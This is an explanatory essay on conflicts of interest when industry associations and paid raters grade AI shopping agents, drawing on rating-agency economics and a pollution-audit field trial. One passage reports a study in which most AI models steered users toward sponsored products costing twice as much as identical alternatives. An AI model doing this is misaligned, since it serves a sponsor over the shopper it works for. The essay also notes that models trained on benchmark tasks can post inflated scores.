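# Conflicts of interest when industry groups rate their members' AI products

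## Who rates a product, who pays, and where conflicts of interest arise

A rating is a published judgement of a product that buyers can use instead of testing the product themselves. It can be a grade, score, rank, badge or certificate, and any body that publishes one is a rater. Some raters are industry groups, which are associations of companies in one trade that get most of their money from those companies. An industry group that rates its own members' products has a conflict of interest because it stands to gain or lose from the result. This old problem has now reached artificial intelligence (AI), where industry associations, certification firms and review sites grade products ranging from chatbots to software that shops on a person's behalf. AILuminate, for example, is one association's set of grades for its members' AI systems.

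Most of these conflicts come from funding ties and membership ties. A funding tie is money that passes from a rated company to its rater, such as fees, advertising, sponsorship or investment. A membership tie is a rated company's place in the rater's governance, through dues, votes, board seats or staff on working groups. A rater with either tie may still report honestly, but the tie gives it a reason not to, often in decisions that outsiders cannot see.

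### Benchmarks, certificates and accreditation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so anyone who has the tasks can use them to compare products. A certificate is narrower. It is a written statement that a product or organisation meets a set standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by two international standards bodies, uses "certification" only for statements by a third party, which must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the product as a user. It calls a maker's statement about its own product a "declaration". Neither a certificate nor a declaration is in itself a legal guarantee.

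An accreditor examines a certifier and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out particular kinds of checks. The accreditor does not assess the product, so a buyer who relies on an accredited certificate relies on both the certifier's judgement of the product and the accreditor's judgement of the certifier. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which used to publish guidance on these matters, closed on 1 January 2026. Its *What is certification?* (2021) now carries a notice that directs readers to the Global Accreditation Cooperation.

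### What a shopping agent does, and why buyers need a rating

A consumer AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a private person, such as buying, booking or managing accounts. Unlike a chatbot that only recommends a television, an agent can also order and pay for it. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" in November 2026 that lets agents pay by American Express, Visa or Mastercard within limits the customer sets. Few people use agents this way so far. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reported that agents placed $20 million of orders through the payment company Stripe over the Black Friday weekend. Stripe handled $40 billion over the same weekend a year earlier, about 2,000 times as much.

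Trying an agent out is a poor way to judge it. Visa (2026) ran 22 AI models from 12 laboratories through 15 shopping tasks, with three attempts at each. A run passed only if the model found out everything the shopper needed and then correctly decided whether to buy. The models passed 57.2% of runs, but they passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time. By these figures, a shopper who saw a model succeed at a task once would have roughly a 40% chance of seeing it fail if it repeated the task twice more.

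A purchase can also look fine and still serve somebody else. The opinion piece *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) describes a study by researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton in which most models steered users towards more expensive sponsored products, even at twice the price of an identical alternative. Shoppers can often prevent this if they know what to tell the model. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reran sponsored-recommendation experiments on twelve models and found that one short instruction from the user removed the effect on every model, except when the sponsored products were harmful. Companies also have a financial reason to steer purchases. Meta's Muse agent is free to use, and Landymore notes that the company hopes to cover its costs from fees on the transactions Muse makes.

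If things go wrong, the customer may bear the loss. Wells Fargo has told customers that they are responsible for how their agents behave with their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026), and other large banks have taken the same position on hacks and mistakes (Collins, *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, 2026). Banks have also warned the public about the fraud risks of shopping agents (Revell, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, 2026). The warnings may well be right, but banks are not a disinterested source for shoppers either. US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into higher-yielding products (Albu, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, 2026).

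### The life of a rating

Suppose ten companies that make shopping agents form an association, which publishes a grade from A to D for each member's agent every spring. Dues rise with sales, so the largest member supplies 30% of the budget and the smallest 2%. The members elect the board, and nobody involved wants to deceive the public.

Engineers from the member companies write the standard, since they know how agents fail. Their main decision is what counts as a failure. For example, an agent might buy a suitable television but choose the sponsored one at twice the price of an identical set. It passes if the rule covers only suitability and fails if the rule also covers price. Scoring also leaves room for choice. A rater using Visa's data could truthfully publish either 57.2%, the share of single attempts that passed, or 34.2%, the share of tasks that a model got right every time. Experts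 honestly disagree about such choices. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey of audit methods from the US civil-liberties group the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes how the lending company Upstart and the monitor checking its loans for unfairness reached an impasse over the proper method. So an outsider who notices a lenient rule can seldom tell whether a membership tie produced it.

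The same tie can hurt companies that are not members. ISO/IEC distinguishes a scheme's "members", who help develop or approve its rules, from its "participants", who only operate under them. An eleventh maker that joined as a participant would compete under rules that its ten rivals wrote.

Someone must then choose which agents and versions to test. In Visa's trial, the five models that cost the most to run passed 67.1% of the time, and the five cheapest passed 50.2%. A member that picks its own entry can therefore benefit from submitting its premium version while most of its customers use the free one. It can also go to several raters and publish only the most favourable grade, a practice called ratings shopping. A voluntary scheme with weak checks risks adverse selection, in which the least trustworthy sellers are the most eager to be certified because they gain the most from it.

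An outside laboratory that does the testing must decide how to score doubtful runs, such as one in which a shop's website stalls and the agent gives up. A laboratory that hopes for next year's contract has a reason not to count that run against the agent, and Bogen says that wanting a long-term relationship with the company under review weakens independence. The testers also decide who sees the tasks beforehand. Model makers who see them can point out errors, and Visa shared its benchmark with leading providers for feedback. But model makers can also train on the tasks, and a high score may then measure little more than memorization.

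The association pays the laboratory out of members' dues. Losing the smallest member over a D would cut next year's budget by 2%, while losing the largest would cut it by 30%. Even without buying a grade outright, money can affect how many tests the association orders or whether it hires the same laboratory again.

Members see their grades before the public does, which lets a maker catch real mistakes in the test. But if only disappointed makers ask for a retest, grades can rise even when every test is sound and the products haven't improved. For example, an erratic agent with an even chance of an A on each test earns an A 50% of the time with a single test, 75% of the time if its maker can request one retest, and 87.5% of the time with two.

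The association also decides which grades to publish, how to word them and when to release them. It could list only the As and Bs, or hold back a D until the maker ships a new version. Presentation matters even when the data are good. *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026) reported on a Visa survey of 2,065 US consumers, in which 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them and 61% said they would trust Visa to manage agents' transactions. Visa was the most trusted brand. The numbers may be accurate, but Visa decided to publish them and also sells the service they favour.

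Conflicts can also arise in the last stage, handling complaints. If a shopper complains to the association that a B-graded agent bought the wrong laptop, the complaint goes to a board that the ten makers elected. The board can order surveillance (ISO/IEC's term for repeating the checks to see whether a statement still holds), suspend the grade, or withdraw it. Each of these actions embarrasses a fellow member and sets a precedent that might later apply to a director's own company. An outsider could settle the matter with a backcheck, in which someone other than the original rater retests a sample of rated products.

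### Who pays the rater

Members' dues are one way to fund product ratings. In the vendor-pays model, the maker of a product chooses and pays the body that rates it. Other raters get their money from readers, advertisers, insurers or taxpayers, and each source of funding influences the ratings differently.

| Payment model | Who pays | Where the pull on the result comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays | The maker, who also picks the rater | A disappointed maker can take next year's fee to a laxer rater |
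| Members' dues | The rated companies together | The group wants to keep every member, above all the largest |
| Buyer subscriptions | People who read the ratings | Little pull from makers, but readers share results freely, so money for testing runs short |
| Advertising and referral fees | Companies that want readers to see or buy their products | A high rank for whoever pays most per click or sale |
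| Insurers | Companies that pay out when a product causes an insured loss | Accuracy about insured losses, and little interest in harm that no policy covers |
| Government | Taxpayers | Budgets, lobbying and political pressure, which can push towards leniency or severity |

Dues have one advantage over the fees that makers pay for their own results in the vendor-pays model, because a member of the association owes the same dues whatever its grade. If the association ranked its ten members, they would also police one another, since one could rise only if another fell. Letter grades remove that check, because all ten agents can have an A and all ten makers would welcome a generous scale.

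A rater funded by buyers can still develop financial ties to the companies it judges. Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, describes its AI adviser, AskCR, as free from commercial influence in *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit*. Its *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce* describes a prototype it has built, "Pay for Trust", in which a shopping agent retrieves the organisation's blender ratings during a purchase. Consumer Reports is also working with Stanford University on a project that plans a neutral rating service for agents, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*. If agent makers one day pay for the blender ratings, Consumer Reports will earn money from companies whose agents it helps to rate.

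### The case for letting an industry rate itself

Defenders of industry rating argue that the people who build shopping agents know how they fail, down to the discount code that changes the total after the customer has approved it, while outsiders tend to test for last year's faults. Builders also have access that outsiders rarely get. Bogen thinks the most independent scrutiny may be necessary where confidence matters most, but grants that people with unrestricted access can trace why a system fails and try out remedies directly. Makers update their agents all the time, so if a public agency took a year to grade one, the graded version would no longer be on sale. The association can retest on the day of a release, and cheaply, because its ten makers share one test bench. When one agent empties a customer's account, shoppers grow wary of all ten, so each maker has good reason to catch faults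 in the others' agents.

The defenders' case is serious, and their argument about access is the hardest part to answer. Bogen worries that organisations free to define the tests of their own systems may choose the methods most likely to make them look good and play down bad results. But the defenders' reasons mostly concern writing and running the tests, and don't obviously justify letting members delay a grade, choose which grades to print or rule on complaints. Defenders can reply that no maker will open its systems to a rater that might publish a bad result without warning. Whether makers would grant access without control over the ratings then depends on what they lose by refusing, and a large retailer or a government could increase that loss by making a grade a condition of sale.

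### Formal independence, financial independence and accuracy

Formal independence is one of three properties that arguments about raters often confuse, though each needs its own test. It concerns who controls the rater, and the evidence for it is in by-laws and voting rights. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. The association of ten is hard to classify under that definition, because no member controls it alone but the ten control it together. The same vocabulary treats checks by a body that the provider controls as the provider's own, and it places promoters of a product on the provider's side. If the association also advertises its members' agents, its certificates look more like joint declarations by the ten members.

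Financial independence depends on where a rater's money comes from. The association could gain formal independence by moving its grading into a separate company with outside directors, but the funding tie would remain if members' dues still paid for the grading. ISO/IEC uses "impartiality" to mean freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest, and a rater can be free of anyone's control without being impartial.

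Grades are accurate if they match what a careful retest would find. A hobbyist who owes nothing to any maker and tries each agent once has both kinds of independence, but the hobbyist's grades would be unreliable because models often fail a task they have just passed. The association's grades might be more accurate, despite its funding ties.

Visa's benchmark shows why the three questions need separate answers. The AI laboratories do not control Visa, but it has commercial links with several of them. Its 2025 announcement, *Find and Buy with AI*, named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity among its collaborators on payments by agents. Those links might encourage generous scores. Visa also sells services that it presents as an answer to low trust in shopping agents, which might encourage harsh scores. Knowing about these interests does not establish whether the 57.2% figure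 is right. Visa has opened the test to the public, so outsiders can attempt the tasks, watch replays of the models' attempts and judge whether the scoring was fair.

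## Economic models of when a paid rater stays honest

A rater with a funding tie also has a reason to be honest. If buyers catch it inflating grades, they will stop trusting it, and makers won't pay for grades that nobody trusts. Economists have modelled when this risk outweighs the money a rater could gain by inflating grades. Their models mostly cover other raters, such as bond-rating agencies and technical standards bodies, so each applies to shopping agents only as far as its assumptions do.

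### The honesty condition

A rater that inflates a grade gains something now and risks losing business later. It stays honest if

g < p × [δ/(1−δ)] × π

Here g is the gain from inflating one grade, p is the chance that buyers find out, and π is the yearly profit the rater would lose after exposure. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar that arrives next year. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar the year after is worth 81 cents. A dollar every year forever, starting next year, is worth 0.9/(1−0.9), or $9, today.

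Suppose g is $60,000, π is $100,000, and δ is 0.9. The rater's future business is then worth $900,000. Inflating the grade gains the rater $60,000 but puts that $900,000 at risk, so it pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 60,000/900,000, or about 6.7%. This threshold varies considerably with the rater's circumstances.

| Case | Value of future business | Inflation pays if the chance of exposure is below |
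|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 90 | 6.7% |
| The rater expects its profit to grow by 5% a year | 164 | 3.7% |
| A rival takes half of the rater's profit | 45 | 13.3% |
| The rater cares less about the future (δ = 0.8) | 40 | 15% |
| The maker is a big client, so the gain is 18 instead of 6 | 90 | 20% |

A growing market for ratings therefore favours honesty, and dependence on one large client works against it. But the condition applies to only one grade at a time, and a rater can lose its reputation only once, however many grades it inflates. Suppose each inflated grade has a 10% chance of being exposed, which is above the 6.7% threshold. Inflating one grade gains 6 and costs 9 on average, so it doesn't pay. Inflating ten grades in the same year gains 60. The chance that at least one is exposed is 65%, so the expected loss is about 59, and inflating all ten pays slightly better than honesty.

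The weakest assumption for AI agents is that buyers have a fair chance of finding out that a grade was inflated. Someone whose agent bought a suitable television at twice the price of an identical set has a working television and sees no reason to complain. Agents also change often. Suppose a fault has a 2% chance of coming to light in each month that the graded version stays on sale. The total chance would be 70% over the life of a five-year bond, but only 5.9% for an agent that its maker replaces after three months. At 5.9%, the rater in the starting case profits from inflating the grade. If the maker replaced the agent after four months, the chance would be 7.8% and honesty would be more profitable. The fault may well survive into the next version, but the rater can then reply that it graded a different product.

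Ratings of AI agents are easier to check than bond ratings because an outsider can rerun a shopping test in days but can't rerun a mortgage. Regular rechecks could therefore make a bad rating far more likely to be exposed than shoppers' complaints alone would. An insurer that certifies agents and also covers their losses has another reason to be careful, since it pays for its mistakes whether or not anyone exposes them.

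### The comparison with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to default, and the borrowers pay them. After 2007 the agencies had to downgrade many mortgage-based products they had rated highly, and they became the standard example of reputation failing to keep a paid rater honest. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this industry using a version of the honesty condition.

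In one model, a rating agency assesses an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments never default, and bad ones sometimes do. The agency sets a fee, receives an imperfect private signal about the investment, and shows a report to the company selling it (the issuer). After seeing the report, the issuer decides whether to buy and publish it. No issuer pays for a bad report, so the agency gains the entire fee by inflating a rating. It reports honestly only if the fee is smaller than the loss of reputation it expects from inflating.

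In the model by Bolton and colleagues, an agency that lies can be caught only if the investment defaults, because investors can then tell whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake. If the agency's signals are right 90% of the time and bad investments default half the time, an agency that inflates a rating after a bad signal has a 45% chance of being caught. Bolton and colleagues call the assumption that investors can tell lies from mistakes somewhat extreme, since in practice it is hard to establish, even afterwards, that an agency misled anyone. The assumption is even more extreme for shopping agents, because no public event like a default prompts everyone to look back at the grade.

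The model also divides investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's incentives, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. When more investors are trusting, the agency can charge more for a good report and is more tempted to inflate ratings. The temptation is also stronger in booms, because investors check less and few investments fail. If the agency rates everything good, sophisticated investors ignore its ratings, only trusting investors buy at the inflated price, and the combined welfare of investors, issuers and the agency is lower than it would be without an agency.

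The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the deals in its sample of pre-crisis securities backed by subprime mortgages. Profits at Moody's, one of the three main rating agencies, tripled between 2002 and 2006. An analyst at one agency wrote in April 2007 that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Webinar slides from Competition Policy International list reasons why concern for long-run reputation failed to restrain the agencies, and most of them correspond to terms in the honesty condition. Margins on the mortgage products were much bigger and issuers could credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere, which raised the gain from inflating ratings. The products were also more opaque, so rating errors were harder to detect, at least at first. According to the same slides, agencies were slow to change their ratings even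 when investors paid them, so who pays does not explain every failure.

Shoppers probably resemble the trusting investors more than the sophisticated ones. A hedge fund with millions at stake may study a rating agency's incentives, but few people will do that before letting an AI agent order groceries. The rating agencies also had protection that raters of shopping agents can't count on. From 1975 US regulators designated which agencies' ratings counted for official purposes, and mergers later left only three, while some investors had to buy highly rated products. Shoppers can ignore a grade, so a rater of agents may lose its audience sooner once people hear that its grades are worthless.

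Competition between agencies has two opposite effects on the honesty condition. Each agency can charge less for a good report when the issuer already has another one, which weakens the temptation to inflate, but each also has less future profit to protect. Whichever effect is larger, an issuer with two reports can publish the better one. For this reason, Bolton and colleagues find that a single agency serves the market better than two under a broad range of conditions. In an extended version, where the model determines the value of a good reputation instead of fixing it in advance, they find that a single agency is better under all of those conditions. They cite evidence that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share.

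### Ratings shopping when every rater is honest

Ratings shopping can mislead buyers even if no rater ever inflates a grade. Suppose an AI agent deserves 5 points out of 10 and three honest raters test it. Each rater is right on average, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If the maker publishes only the best of the three scores, the published score will average about 5.85. The average overstatement would be 0.56 points with two raters, 1.16 with five, and 1.54 with ten.

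When a maker publishes only its highest score, a careful buyer could subtract the excess if they knew how many raters the maker had approached. But makers publish a single score whether they asked one rater or ten. If two agents are equally good and one maker asks one rater while its competitor asks three, the competitor will publish the higher score three times out of four.

The effect grows with the noise in the scores, which makes it a particular problem for AI agents because their performance is so erratic. Suppose an agent passes 57% of shopping tasks in the long run, about the average in Visa's trial, and three raters each try it once on 15 tasks of their own choosing. Chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, and the best of the three would overstate the pass rate by about 11 points. If each rater used 150 tasks, the excess would fall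 to about 3 points. But longer tests are expensive, and a maker that plans to shop around for a rating gains from cheap, noisy ones.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled this connection in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. The raters in their model report their findings truthfully. Even so, as Bolton and colleagues summarise the result, noisier information gives issuers more opportunity to shop for a good rating and take advantage of naive buyers. A product that is hard to assess therefore invites more shopping than a simple one. This could explain some inflated ratings without anyone having behaved badly, so a high published grade is weak evidence that a rater was corrupt.

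The arithmetic assumes that raters err independently. Raters that reuse the same public tasks would make many of the same errors, so a maker would gain less by choosing among their scores. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, publishing the best of three scores would add 0.42 points instead of 0.85. The shared errors would still mislead buyers whichever score the maker published.

In the model of Bolton and colleagues, inflation and shopping need different remedies. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies under which issuers pay up front, whatever the report turns out to be. In the model this removes the agency's reason to inflate, but issuers can still hide a bad report. Preventing that requires a rule that every rating an issuer has asked for must be published. Fees paid in advance may also weaken an agency's incentive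 to invest in accurate methods, so Bolton and colleagues suggest that someone should oversee those methods as well. Even all three measures together wouldn't stop a maker from avoiding a rater that it expects to be harsh. Payment up front also wouldn't remove a rater's incentive to please a maker to win next year's contract, and a rater of frequently updated agents would be renegotiating its contracts all the time.

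### Why a certifier may reveal very little

Honest raters can also disappoint buyers by telling them little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied certifiers that learn a product's quality and then choose what to disclose. He showed that in a class of markets, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether a product meets some minimal standard, and can still keep a large share of the value for itself.

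For example, suppose ten makers each sell one agent, and the agents are worth $10, $20 and so on up to $100. Buyers know this range but can't tell the agents apart. A certifier first considers publishing each agent's exact value. Only the makers of the best agents gain by paying for this. If the certifier charges everyone the same fee, it earns the most, $150, with a fee of about $30. The makers of the five best agents pay, and the other five agents sell uncertified at their average value of $30.

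Now suppose that the certifier offers only a badge, with a standard so low that all ten agents pass. Buyers pay $55, the average value, for any agent with the badge. They assume that an agent without one must be the $10 agent, so each maker will pay up to $45 for the badge. The certifier earns up to $450, three times as much as before, while buyers learn nothing about which agents are better. The badge is truthful, and the certifier has not favoured anyone. The maker of the best agent earns less than it would if buyers knew every agent's value.

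This depends on buyers reacting to a missing badge. A shopper who has never heard of the badge won't suspect an agent that lacks it, so makers will pay little for it. A newcomer that rates AI agents may therefore have to publish detailed results to attract attention, and would be more tempted to say less once its badge became familiar. Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. This seems to conflict with the finding that a second credit rating agency makes things worse, but Lizzeri assumes that buyers draw the right conclusion from what a certifier leaves out. The credit rating model assumes trusting investors who don't notice that anything is missing.

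The example also treats quality as fixed, although makers keep changing their agents. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), sellers choose how good to make their products. A certifier raises quality because buyers can reward it, but not to the level it would reach if buyers knew everything. The certifier can do equally well for itself with full, partial or noisy disclosure. Whether a rater publishes a simple pass mark or a detailed score sheet therefore does not show whether it has a conflict of interest.

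### Why sellers choose lenient certifiers

Under the vendor-pays model, makers choose among certifiers that differ in strictness. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses this choice, known as forum shopping. A stricter certifier is less likely to approve a product, but its approval persuades more buyers. Makers therefore look for the most lenient certifier whose approval will still persuade enough buyers.

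In a simple version, a product's value to buyers is the sum of a part they can see and a part they can't. Suppose an AI agent's known merits and risks make it worth −2 to buyers, and its hidden quality is equally likely to be anything between −10 and +10. Without a certificate, buyers expect a loss and stay away. A certifier that cared only about buyers would approve the agent if its hidden quality was above 2, which makes the total positive and happens 40% of the time. But the maker can find a friendlier certifier that approves any agent with a hidden quality above −6, which happens 80% of the time. The agents that pass have an average hidden quality of 2, which offsets the −2. Buyers therefore break even on average and accept the certificate, even though half of the approved agents leave them worse off.

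A maker with a worse reputation needs a stricter certifier or has to offer a concession. If shoppers start at −4, they will trust a certifier only if it approves no more than 60% of such agents. The maker could instead offer a concession worth 2, such as a lower price, and use the friendlier certifier. Lerner and Tirole's general result is that the more attractive a product already looks, the friendlier the certifier its seller chooses and the fewer concessions the seller makes. A certificate from its own industry group might therefore be enough for a well-known technology company but not for a start-up.

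Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, compared the model with data on nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards. Bodies that favoured technology owners demanded weaker concessions from them, for example on patent licensing. These bodies also tended to work in more mature fields, which the researchers took as a sign that the technology was attractive. The link between strictness and concessions was stronger where a body had many competitors, as one would expect if owners had a real choice. The data fit the theory, but they come from markets where the users of a standard are often companies with their own engineers and lawyers.

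Lerner and Tirole assume that buyers know how lenient each certifier is, which may well be false for AI agents. A shopper who sees an unfamiliar badge can't tell whether the certifier rejects 60% of applicants or none. If shoppers treat all badges alike, even the maker of a terrible agent can use the most lenient certifier without penalty, and nothing prevents adverse selection. Where the assumption holds, lenient certification needn't be a reason to intervene. Lerner and Tirole find that regulation can't improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards, and that partial regulation makes society worse off when standards are attractive.

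### When the members run the rater

Membership ties raise a different problem from fees, because companies that control their rater don't need to threaten to leave it. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) examines how hard an industry body that polices its own members, such as the New York Stock Exchange, would try to catch fraud if its only aim was its members' welfare.

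In one model, a customer hires a member of the body, for example to invest money, and only the member sees whether the investment turns out well. A dishonest member can report a good result as a bad one and keep the difference. To prevent this, the body can investigate complaints and punish liars, or the customer can offer the member a large enough share of any reported success that lying is no longer profitable. Punishment is cheaper for the customer, but it works only if investigations are frequent enough.

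The members compete on price, and they would all earn more if customers had to rely on success fees. The body can arrange this without any agreement on prices by investigating rarely. If all customers have equally good alternatives, it investigates so little that the fees absorb everything customers would gain from the service. If some customers have better alternatives than others, it investigates more, because too little enforcement would drive those customers away, but still less than customers would choose. This answers part of the industry's defence that a scandal at one company hurts them all, since the members choose weak enforcement even after taking account of lost customers.

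The threat of government investigation affects how much an industry body investigates its members, even if the government never acts. DeMarzo and colleagues assume that officials can also investigate, but at greater cost, and that they decide whether to do so after seeing how much the body investigates. Members dislike government investigations because the extra cost drives customers away, so the body investigates just enough to make government enforcement unnecessary.

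Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, turned the model into a laboratory game in which people played the body and the government. In their main version, a government investigation costs four times as much as one by the body. Each player can investigate 0%, 32% or 67% of complaints, and the government moves second. The payoffs below measure members' profits and customers' gains.

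| Complaints the body investigates | Members / customers with no government | Government's best reply | Members / customers after that reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 / 1 | Investigate 67% | 8 / 6 |
| 32% | 17 / 7 | Investigate another 32% | 10 / 9 |
| 67% | 11 / 13 | Do nothing | 11 / 13 |

Without the threat of government investigation, the body does best by investigating 32% of complaints. Under that threat it does best at 67%, which nearly doubles the customers' gain and costs the members about a third of their profit. Van Koten and Ortmann report that the results supported the theory. In two of the eight versions they worked out, however, the body earns more even under that threat by investigating about a third of complaints and leaving the rest to the government.

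The experiment tests whether people respond to such incentives, but it can't show whether a real industry faces them. The players saw the payoffs, and the government could always step in. An industry group that grades AI agents has much less to fear if officials lack the staff to test agents or can't see how many complaints the group actually follows up. The model also assumes that the body sets its investigation rate in advance and keeps to it. A real group could promise tough checks while legislators were paying attention, then quietly relax them a year later.

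Shoppers who use AI agents are also in a weaker position than the customers in the model. Those customers know how lax the body is and protect themselves by paying success fees, so members end up honest but expensive. Shoppers don't negotiate an agent's terms, and many pay nothing for it. If an industry group seldom checks whether its members' agents steer purchases towards sponsors, shoppers can't use success fees to encourage honesty. Weak enforcement would then lead more to bad purchases than to high fees, and bad purchases are harder to notice. The group also has fewer sanctions than a stock exchange, which can fine a broker or bar it from trading, while a company that loses its grade can keep selling its agent.

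## Experiments on auditors who are paid by the firms they check

Economic models can show when a paid rater would profit from inflating a grade, but not how often real raters do it. To find out, researchers need to compare paid ratings with the truth and, ideally, change how some raters are paid while leaving the rest alone. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did both with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Psychologists have also run laboratory experiments on biased judgement and on disclosure. None of this work involved AI products, so it is better evidence of how people behave when a client cares about the result than of how accurate any AI rating is.

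### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. This was a legally required vendor-pays model, and a factory that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

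As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications and be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). Plants that reported a payment paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

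The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use these private auditors. Chance decided which plants kept the usual arrangement (240) and which got a new one (233). For the second group, the researchers and the regulator made four changes in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
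3. Engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They visited unannounced, typically about 10 days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

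Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the usual arrangement, without warning those plants' auditors. These visits made it possible to compare auditors' reports with an independent tester's findings in both groups.

| Share of pollution readings within the legal limit | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
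| According to the backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| False compliance (the difference) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported about 29 of every 100 readings as within the limit when they were actually above it. The new arrangement cut that share by 23.4 percentage points, or 81%.

The false readings clustered just below the legal limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. For airborne particles, auditors under the usual arrangement reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% were in that range in the backchecks. The auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, compared with 59% in the backchecks. Under the new arrangement, the share that auditors reported just below the limit fell to 39%. The share in the backchecks was 14%, so some false reporting continued.

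Dishonest auditors may not explain the whole gap. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day, whereas the backchecks were a surprise. But plants in both groups knew their audit dates, so this can't easily explain why the gap was so much smaller under the new arrangement.

A change of auditors doesn't explain the improvement either. In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both arrangements at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new arrangement than at plants under the old one. A firm could be fairly honest or much less so depending on who paid it, so a rater's general reputation is a poor guide to any particular rating.

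### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement. Most of the fall was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the estimated fall comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

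The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. The worst polluters made almost all of the reductions, probably because the regulator was much more likely to take harsh action against them. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have improved behaviour only where somebody was likely to act on them. If shoppers, retailers and regulators ignore the grades of AI agents, more accurate grades may not lead to better agents.

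### Why nobody knows which change worked

Every plant in the new arrangement got all of the changes, so the trial can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change on its own precisely. They also expected the effect of each change to depend on the others. If a central pool pays the fee but the plant still chooses the auditor, lenient auditors will still get more work. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements, and an auditor who gets a higher fee without any checks can keep the extra money. Backchecks would be a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still attracted clients.

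In the trial, reported pollution under the new arrangement rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the comparison group, at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but all the auditors in the new arrangement became eligible for them at the same time, so something else that changed for that group at the turn of the year could have caused the rise. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck at one plant also reported more accurately at plants under the usual arrangement, perhaps because they realised that somebody could check those too.

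The 81% cut is therefore evidence for the package as a whole. An industry group that pooled its members' fees but let each member choose its own tester couldn't expect the same result. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the gains might shrink if auditors and backcheckers began to collude.

### Bias without dishonesty

An auditor who files a reading without taking it knows that the reading is false. The honesty condition describes this kind of deliberate choice by comparing the gain from inflating a grade with the risk of exposure. But a rater can also favour a client while trying to be fair. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

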